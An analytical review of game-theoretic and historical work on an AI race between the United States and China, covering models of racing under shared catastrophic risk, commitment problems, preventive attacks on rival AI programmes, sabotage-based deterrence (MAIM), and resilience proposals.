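Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the states hold back the most powerful version of the technology when each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and always use it when the risk is below about 17 per cent. Research that cut the risk per use from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. At higher enmity, the technology has to be more dangerous before the states hold back.

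The main model assumes that a disaster harms both sides, but fear of losing can make a state reckless even when a disaster would harm only that state. The American armed forces modernised their aircraft rapidly during the Second World War, and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The United States bore those losses itself and accepted them to avoid losing the war.

### A disaster that cancels out

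David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion about disasters that harm everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states that are close to being able to deploy AGI. If the AGI is safe, it is worth *V*. The first state to deploy gets a share 1 − *S* of that value, and the follower gets *S*. Deploying costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *p*, and if it isn't, each state suffers damage *D*.

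The leader can expect

(1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

and the follower can expect

*SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

Leading is better than following if the first amount is larger. The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

A state that wanted to know whether deployment was worth the risk would instead ask whether the leader's payoff was above zero. The damage then stays in the calculation:

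*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*)

If *I* = 10, *p* = 0.8, *D* = 200 and the follower gets nothing, leading beats following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it is worth the risk only above 62.5. Tan concludes that states deploy at an expected loss between those values, a range he calls the "suicide region".

At *V* = 40, for example, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each state would rather lead and lose 22 less. Doubling the damage to 400 raises the expected losses to 58 and 80, but the difference is still 22. The upper threshold rises to 112.5 and the lower one doesn't move, so a worse disaster widens the range between them without deterring either state.

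In Tan's nuclear comparison, a state that doesn't attack suffers no damage, because a secure second strike deters its rival too. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* is then worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

With the same numbers, this threshold is 62.5, and it rises to 112.5 if the damage doubles. The same formula determines whether AGI is worth deploying when the follower gets nothing. Unlike the AGI developer, the nuclear attacker follows this threshold, because waiting is safe. If retaliation were almost certain and *p* fell to 0.1, the nuclear threshold would be 1,900.

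The damage cancels in the AGI race only if both states' systems are equally likely to be safe. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, deploying first cuts its expected damage by 20, more than the cost of 10. It should then deploy even if AGI is worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from going first. A larger disaster makes this motive stronger. Tan points out that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified competing partly by saying that others would be less responsible, and at most one of them can be the safest. But a state that thought its rival's AGI had a 90 per cent chance of being safe would wait until *V* reached 37.5.

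Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. States might conclude that *D* is larger than they thought, which wouldn't change the lower threshold. But they would probably also conclude that AI is less likely to be safe, which would raise the threshold under Tan's own formula. If *p* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold would double to 25, because an unsafe AGI doesn't deliver the prize. This restraint is modest, since the value at which deployment is worth the risk would rise to 325.

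### How much must the follower get?

Raising the follower's share makes leading less attractive. The table uses the original numbers, with the damage at 200.

| Follower's share | Leading beats following above | Deploying is worth its risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 78.1 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 4/9 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

The range between the thresholds closes when they are equal:

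*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*) = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*)

Cancelling *p* and multiplying out gives *IS* = (1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)*D*, or

*D* = *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*))

If the damage is greater than this, there is a range of values of AGI at which states deploy at an expected loss. If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so any shared damage creates such a range. The condition printed in Tan's paper includes *V*, which can't be correct because neither threshold depends on *V*.

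Solving for the follower's share gives

*S* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

which is 4/9 in the example. Tan derives the same share by asking when states would deploy only if AGI was worth the risk to both of them together. Their combined expected damage is 80, so with the cost of 10 they would need a value of 90/0.8, or 112.5.

A follower's share of 4/9 is close to half, and the worse the disaster, the closer to half it has to be. Small concessions help little, because most of the improvement comes as the shares approach equality. A share of 0.2 raises the lower threshold only from 12.5 to 20.8, far below 112.5, and it raises the upper threshold by more, because the leader keeps less of the prize. Even if governments could agree on a nearly equal split, the follower would have to believe that the winner would honour it.

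### If both states can wait

Tan compares leading with following, where following means that the rival deploys. If neither state deploys, both avoid the disaster and get a payoff of zero, which is far better than losing 18 or 40.

Suppose AGI is worth 40 and the follower gets nothing. If both states try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 29. If its rival tries to deploy, a state should try too, because it would lose 40 by waiting. But if its rival waits, it should also wait, because it would lose 18 by deploying. The range in which Tan expects states to deploy at a loss is therefore the same range in which both would be content to wait if each trusted the other to wait.

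How much trust states need depends on the second-place payoff. If a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability *r*, it expects to lose 40*r* by waiting and 18(1 − *r*) + 29*r* by deploying. Waiting is better as long as *r* is below 62 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes with that payoff.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below |
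|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| The follower gets a fifth of the prize | 84% |
| A disaster does twice as much damage | 84% |
| A rival's safe victory costs the follower a further 20 | 49% |

Here a worse disaster gives the states more reason to hold back, because waiting can now prevent it. If coming second is worse, they still have more reason to deploy, because a state loses more when it wrongly trusts its rival to wait.

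Waiting could also make AGI safer. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe after time *t* spent on safety research is *p* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is how fast the research progresses. If two years of research bring the chance to 80 per cent, about 3.7 years bring it to 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the leader's expected payoff would be 18 instead of −18, and the two states' combined expected payoff would be 8 instead of −58.

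*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the choice that Tan leaves out, with two countries each deciding whether to develop AGI at a normal or accelerated pace. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the loser receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

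If both are going at the normal pace, each has an even chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises that chance to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Restraint is therefore stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone, if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, a country gains 24 by accelerating alone. A shared cost of 30 would be enough to stop it from accelerating, but a cost of 10 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Raising the second-place payoff from 20 to 60 cuts the gain to 12, so a much smaller shared cost would be enough for restraint.

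Even when the danger is large, mutual racing is a stable outcome, as well as mutual restraint. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear *c* whether or not the state races too, so *c* cancels out of the state's decision, just as *D* does in Tan's model. In both models, a state should therefore race if it is sure that its rival is racing, but the models differ on whether it should be sure.

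Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice before the race begins. Once a race is under way, he argues, the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of two governments weeks away from deploying AGI, but it is a weaker assumption about the years before then, especially as China's published plans give little sign that its government is racing towards AGI. Tan accepts that a state would stop worrying about being overtaken if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from ready, though he expects the rush to return when the rival gets close.

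Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In a second version of their model, the countries keep choosing until one of them develops AGI. Suppose accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, restraint is stable only if it gives each country at least 1.6 more per round than cheating does. At 50 per cent, it has to give at least 14 more. Restraint seems unlikely to bring more than cheating before AGI arrives, since customers pay for better models. The countries would probably have to rely on the threat of resuming the race, which works only if each can tell when the other is cheating.

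*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic about repeated choices. In its model, two rivals can sabotage each other as well as cooperate, and in a single encounter both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first. But Root, too, finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

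### Can one state make the race safer?

In Tan's model, a careful state gains no safety if its rival deploys anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Each of two states either races to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still might, and if it did, everyone would avoid the risk.

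In the model, a safe victory is worth 1 to a state and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A loss of control harms each state by some multiple of the value of a safe victory. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states that can predict fairly well who will win.

| Winner's advantage | Pausing is best if the rival pauses, when loss of control costs at least | Pausing is best even if the rival races, when loss of control costs at least |
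|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner-take-all) | 1.6 times a safe victory | 8.9 times |
| 0.7 | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.4 | 0.04 times | 2.9 times |

Even in a winner-take-all race, a government should pause alone if it thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. Anyone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction would presumably accept that ratio. But the 15 per cent figure also covers disasters short of extinction, and governments may discount a danger nobody has seen. The result also depends heavily on how much racing improves a state's odds of winning. If the outcome is twice as uncertain in the model, the ratios in the top row fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

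The leader has less to lose from restraint than the follower does. Suppose the race is winner-take-all and one state would win 80 per cent of the time if both took the same precautions. If its rival pauses, the leader should pause too once the harm from losing control reaches 0.04 times the value of a safe victory. For the follower, the threshold is 3.1 times that value, because pausing probably confirms its defeat. If America is ahead, its leaders may therefore see a proposal to stop as prudent, while China's leaders may see it as surrender.

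Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how any government would weigh loss of control against defeat. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has an election to think about too.

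### Watching and responding

Competitors can restrain each other even without an agreement if each can see what the other is doing and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

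Suppose each year at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent, and safety knowledge advances at 40 per cent of full speed. Profits then grow about 6 percentage points a year faster if the firms race than if they keep pace with safety. If getting ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster above 6 per cent a year, both firms are better off keeping pace forever than racing forever.

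In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm races when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer stable, even though the disaster would harm both firms equally. This is the opposite of Tan's result. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond to the other, and the leader never takes everything, so a follower still earns profits and can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that expects to be disarmed if it loses would be in a race more like Tan's.

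They find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model learn how close the race is but can't respond to each other's later choices, so they mostly use the information to judge how much safety they can keep without losing. Monitoring is more useful when a state that sees its rival slow down can slow down too.

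*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. In its example, three companies take AI from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each company puts into making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without a common limit on speed, lowers the chance only to 54 per cent. Slowing down reduces the risk more in this model because more safety research is done before each new level of capability arrives.

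The companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap if the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if it starts at 25 per cent.

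These percentages are weak evidence about real companies because Gan's method partly builds in a large role for the prize. He assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, then worked out how strong the contest had to be to explain that share. His finding about restraint by a single company is more useful. When one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, so much of the danger remains.

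A country that holds back also leaves itself exposed. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), mutual restraint can benefit both countries, but only while each still has time to respond if the other secretly advances. Suppose a country needs four months to discover that its rival has cheated and to restart its own programme. It can safely hold back if a lead takes six months to become decisive, but not if it takes three, even if its rival is keeping its word.

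## When would a state that fears losing attack its rival's AI programme?

A state that can't catch up and doesn't trust its rival might try to destroy the rival's AI programme while it still can. An attack would be enormously risky between nuclear powers, and both sides would usually do better with a bargain in which the leader keeps its programme, shares the benefits and promises to leave the other country alone. But the leader might have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong enough to break it safely.

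James Fearon described this commitment problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states can go to war even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would prefer a settlement, because a rising state can't bind itself to offer generous terms once it is stronger.

### A promise that won't last

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide one unit of wealth or territory in each of ten periods. If they fight now, the declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning all ten units, but it loses 0.1 units per period to the war. War is therefore worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 4 units, to the declining state.

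If they don't fight, the most the rising state can give up now is the whole of the current unit. From the next period on, it only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting then. That is the declining state's later chance of winning, *p*, minus the cost of 0.1, and never less than zero. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 9 × (*p* − 0.1)

or just 1 if *p* is 0.1 or less.

| Later chance of winning | Share in each later period | Most that peace is worth | Better choice now |
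|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.43 | 0.33 | 4 | About equal |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | Peace |

If war inflicts equal losses on both sides, it destroys two of the ten units and leaves each side with an expected 4. Splitting all ten units equally would give each side 5. The rising state would gladly promise that split today, but if *p* falls to 0.1, it can cut the declining state's share to zero in the second period. The declining state would have to accept, since fighting would gain it nothing by then.

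A decline of the same size can be safe if it happens more slowly. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in steps of 0.05, war is worth 4 to it in the first period and 3.15 in the second. It loses 0.85 by waiting, which the rising state can make up from the current unit, and it loses less at each later step. So a sudden intelligence explosion is more likely to provoke an attack than the slow spread of a technology like electricity, even if both lead to the same balance of power.

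Uncertainty about the decline also makes an attack less likely. Suppose the declining state sees a chance *q* that its odds will fall to 0.1, and otherwise expects them to stay at 0.5. Peace is then worth up to 4.6 − 3.6*q* to it, so attacking is better only if *q* is above one in six.

Nuclear weapons on either side make an attack less attractive. A declining state with an arsenal that will survive can't become helpless, so its later share stays high. If the rising state has an arsenal, attacking it is far more dangerous. Raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.4 per period cuts the value of war to 1, which is no better than peace even when *p* falls to 0.1, and losing several cities would surely be worse than that. If the declining state expects AI to expose its submarines, it can no longer count on its own arsenal for protection, but it still has to fear its rival's.

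### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might look trivial once AI had made the country much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could also behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Governments normally worry about their reputation because they will need other countries again, but a dominant country might not need them. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if breaking it benefited the United States.

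Even a sincere promise might not last, because leaders and their aims change, particularly when they gain a power that nobody has held before. A Chinese government that trusted the current US president would still have to consider whether it could trust the next one.

A private company's lead could cause the same fear. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed every human player at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. So the Chinese government might feel threatened by an American company even if Washington had no plans to use the company's AI.

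Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other governments. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50, 60 and 70 per cent, each assuming the one before. The combined chance is 21 per cent, above the one-in-six limit in the earlier example. If reassurance lowered just the last figure to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 15 per cent and peace would be the better choice. If the rival expected to catch up eventually, the promise of restraint would need to hold only until then.

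### Why nobody attacked the Soviet or Chinese bomb

The United States faced a version of this problem from 1945, when it had the only atomic bombs and knew its monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Others made similar proposals over the next few years, but no president adopted them.

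The United States couldn't count on winning such a war easily. It had about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. NSC 68, a secret policy review from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. Washington also thought it had more time than it did. In 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August of that year.

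China's programme looked like an easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop it or tolerate an American attack. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the military balance enough to justify a strike. Americans also couldn't be sure they had found every important site, so bombing might only delay the programme by a few years. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

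American estimates were wrong again in August 1964, when intelligence analysts thought China probably wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one in October, using enriched uranium when the analysts had expected plutonium. Bombing the plants that most worried the analysts might have missed the ones that supplied the bomb.

In August 1969, five months after fighting broke out on the Soviet border with China, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. China had already been testing nuclear weapons for almost five years. It put its forces on alert but also agreed to border talks. The threat may therefore have worked as pressure without an attack, though the Soviet Union did not stop the nuclear programme.

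Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. But fear of nuclear retaliation alone doesn't explain why the Soviet Union and China were not attacked between 1945 and 1969, because the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949 and China had none before October 1964. Their size, their armies and potential attackers' doubts about what bombing would achieve also protected them. The United States and China have all of these protections today, and both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

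### How the case for racing becomes a case for attack

People who want their country to race to superintelligence generally assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and point out that, if both are true, the rival state has a reason to attack. If American officials think losing would leave the United States at China's mercy, Chinese officials should think the same about losing to the United States.

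An attack would have to come before the leader had superintelligence, because if the leader could still be deterred afterwards, it would not have a decisive advantage. China would gain nothing from starting an all-out nuclear war, but it might hope to keep a smaller attack from escalating. It could use cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, because these seem less likely to provoke full retaliation.

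They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious danger of war, and each would weaken the reasons for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case it probably isn't racing. The United States might conceal its progress, but a huge project leaves traces in its electricity use, construction and supply chains. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

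If China can steal American research, it can keep up and the United States loses its lead. But security good enough to stop the theft gives China more reason to attack. If the United States also moves its best researchers and chips to one closely guarded site, it gives an attacker a single target.

This is a strong reply to anyone confident of both assumptions. But a government that cared above all about survival would also fear attacking a nuclear power. Suppose being dominated is as bad as nuclear war, and an attack has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. If it doesn't cause a war, it has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the rival for good. The attack then lowers the total danger only if the chance of domination without it is above about 29 per cent. If the chance of stopping the rival is only 30 per cent, that threshold rises to about 45 per cent.

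### When would an attack seem worthwhile?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025; later version at RAND) examines the political conditions that would make an attack tempting. According to the newsletter Import AI, the main ones are the kind of power shift a government expects, how well different forms of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

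Only some of these conditions held in the first nuclear age. American officials expected the Soviet bomb to shift the balance of power, but they doubted that an atomic attack would win a war. In 1964 they expected a Chinese bomb to shift the balance only slightly. AI could cause a more dangerous shift if progress is sudden, but an attack would be at least as hard to carry out and would have much worse consequences.

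Drawing on the RAND paper, Import AI raises the possibility that warning officials about AGI's power could lead them to regulate it more carefully, but could also make them more willing to attack a country that is developing it. The warnings still seem worthwhile because governments can't prepare for a technology they know nothing about, but exaggerating the benefits of coming first could do real harm.

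Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They think an attack is more likely when a country already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than when a country is trying to stop its rival from developing it first.

The earlier example suggests one possible reason. Suppose a country with a monopoly has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now but would have only a 0.5 chance once its rival caught up. It would do better to attack if the cost of war were below 0.8 per period. For a country whose chance was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the cost would have to be below 0.4. Both face the same drop, but the monopolist has a better chance of winning now. It would also know that AGI was possible, and it could use its AGI to plan the attack. Even so, the United States never used its nuclear monopoly this way.

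American analysts have begun to discuss attacking China, even though the United States is ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also raises the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes this proposal in an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes it as widely criticised. The CNAS report also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China gets it first, and theft might remove the reason for an attack.

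CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, or both have it. A country that fears losing would be most tempted to attack in the second phase, and a country that alone has AGI would be most tempted in the third. But CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government might not know which phase it was in until it was too late to attack.

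### Would a government really do it?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a programme, and physical strikes would mean bombing a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over activity that looks harmless from outside. A data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one running office software.

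The political scepticism that makes war unlikely could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The Cuban case is better evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks than that they will bomb a nuclear power, because President Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and left the Soviet Union a way to back down.

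Many people already fear a war over Taiwan, and an AI race would make a crisis there harder to contain. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. If China and the United States were already at war, attacking data centres would be a less drastic step. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States, so they are already military targets in war.

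Simulations offer a little evidence on how people might behave. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, teams play governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI, and that the game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. Players are told to take such AI seriously, and they don't face the consequences of a war. The game therefore shows what people might do if they held the winner-take-all belief, but not how likely a real government is to hold it.

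*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures give officials time to discover that an alarm was false.

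### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say the threat of attack could keep the peace. If any country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no country would try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They argue that the great powers are already close to this situation and should make it more stable.

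Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the options from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, covert damage to cables and power lines, assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear attacks, including a detonation high above the country that would wreck electronics across a wide area. China would be much more likely to use the milder options.

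In nuclear deterrence, a country with a second-strike capability threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a country has to act before it suffers any harm, against a rival's AI project that might be years from success or never succeed.

Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the proposal correctly describes what will happen.

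Taken literally, the same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage and a 17 per cent chance that the United States refuses to back down afterwards. They are rough guesses, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. They seem much higher than Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, partly because Delaney counts cyberattacks, which needn't lead to war. But even a fraction of that risk would make a policy meant to prevent war look much less attractive.

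An attack that delayed the United States by six months could also bring China level or put it ahead, since the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind. Washington would then have a reason to sabotage Chinese projects in return. Delaney thinks China might agree to limit its own AI as well, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a slowdown.

### Where is the line?

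Sabotage can deter a country only if its leaders know roughly what would provoke it. No obvious event makes an AI project intolerable to a rival. AI that speeds up AI research is one candidate, but this is already happening at American companies, and no one has bombed them. A country that is ahead could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, never taking a step large enough to justify an attack.

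Delaney replies that a vague line can still deter. Russia, for example, probably sends fewer aircraft into NATO airspace than it would if it knew that nobody would ever shoot one down. Delaney adds that a country could show where its line was by starting with minor cyberattacks, then pausing to negotiate. But NATO can see an aircraft crossing a border, whereas an AI company may not know that sabotage caused a failed training run. If the company blames a software fault, the attack may delay its work but can't deter anyone. If the attacker admits responsibility to make its point, it risks retaliation.

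Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be poor as well. Suppose China thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an American project is close to superintelligence, and that its spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the project were close, but also 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then have only an even chance of being right. China could reduce the risk of error by waiting for more evidence, but waiting is dangerous if an intelligence explosion takes only months.

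Sarah Kreps argues, in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that faster progress towards AGI could improve stability by sooner ending an ambiguous period in which governments might misjudge one another. But faster progress could also make the shift in power more abrupt, which is when the commitment problem is worst.

### Could sabotage stop an AI programme?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a smaller attack could work because the largest concentrations of chips are still in relatively few places. Both could be right, since destroying a few sites might delay the next model by months, but stopping a programme permanently would require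 finding the chips everywhere else.

Trained models are also easier to preserve than nuclear factories. A company can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying the data centre that trained it doesn't destroy the model. The attacker would have to keep the rival from getting enough working chips to improve the model, possibly for years. Each new attack would risk escalating the war.

A cyberattack can slow a programme without starting a war, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. But Iran soon replaced the machines, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on an AI company could do more lasting damage if it planted hidden flaws that made a government distrust its own models. Delaney points out that China might get some of this effect merely by claiming to have planted such flaws.

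A country could make the situation more dangerous by improving its defences against sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, a rival could stop them only with missile strikes, and would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. For the same reason, Delaney says that people who want MAIM to work should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. He also says they should build data centres far from cities and military bases, where an attack would kill fewer people.

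Few governments would deliberately leave their best AI open to foreign hackers, because a weakness that let a rival sabotage a model might also let that rival or a criminal group steal it. A government would have to weigh this certain vulnerability against a possible reduction in the risk of missile strikes.

An agreed rule could at least make the threshold clearer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes a treaty that would openly allow attacks, including narrowly targeted airstrikes, to stop a banned project after diplomacy had failed. The attacks would have to end once the danger had passed. The members would be enforcing a limit they had accepted for themselves, unlike a country trying to protect its own position. But if the project belonged to the United States or China, the members would still have to decide whether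 to bomb a nuclear power.

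## What could make second place in AI easier to accept?

If a government can accept coming second, it has much less reason to bomb a rival's data centres or neglect safety. How bad second place would be depends partly on what governments and companies do beforehand. They could protect the loser, promise it a share of the gains, limit how far ahead the winner gets, or help smaller countries run good AI without the winner's permission.

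### Keeping the ability to resist

A nuclear power can protect itself most directly by making sure it could still retaliate. Fearon's suggestions, such as decoys and launch systems cut off from outside networks, would cost far less than catching up in AI. But surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Suppose a submarine has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, but enemy hackers have cut its chance of receiving a launch order to 60 per cent. The chance of retaliation is then 54 per cent. A better submarine, with a 99 per cent chance of surviving, would raise this only to 59 per cent, while better communications, with a 90 per cent chance of delivering the order, would raise it to 81 per cent.

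Britain has an old remedy for this problem. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. No hacker can alter a letter in a safe at sea. But the commander has to infer from the lack of radio signals that the government is gone, and an enemy could jam real signals or fake them. The letter also doesn't help if AI can find the submarine.

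A nuclear force that can survive an attack doesn't have to launch on warning, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They present this as a way to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than as a plan to win the race or slow it down. A country that could withstand the first use of a rival's new AI would have time to respond and less reason to attack early.

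Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, makes a similar proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he would add better intelligence on rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Resilience here means dispersing and defending data centres, and preparing power grids, hospitals and the public to cope with disruption.

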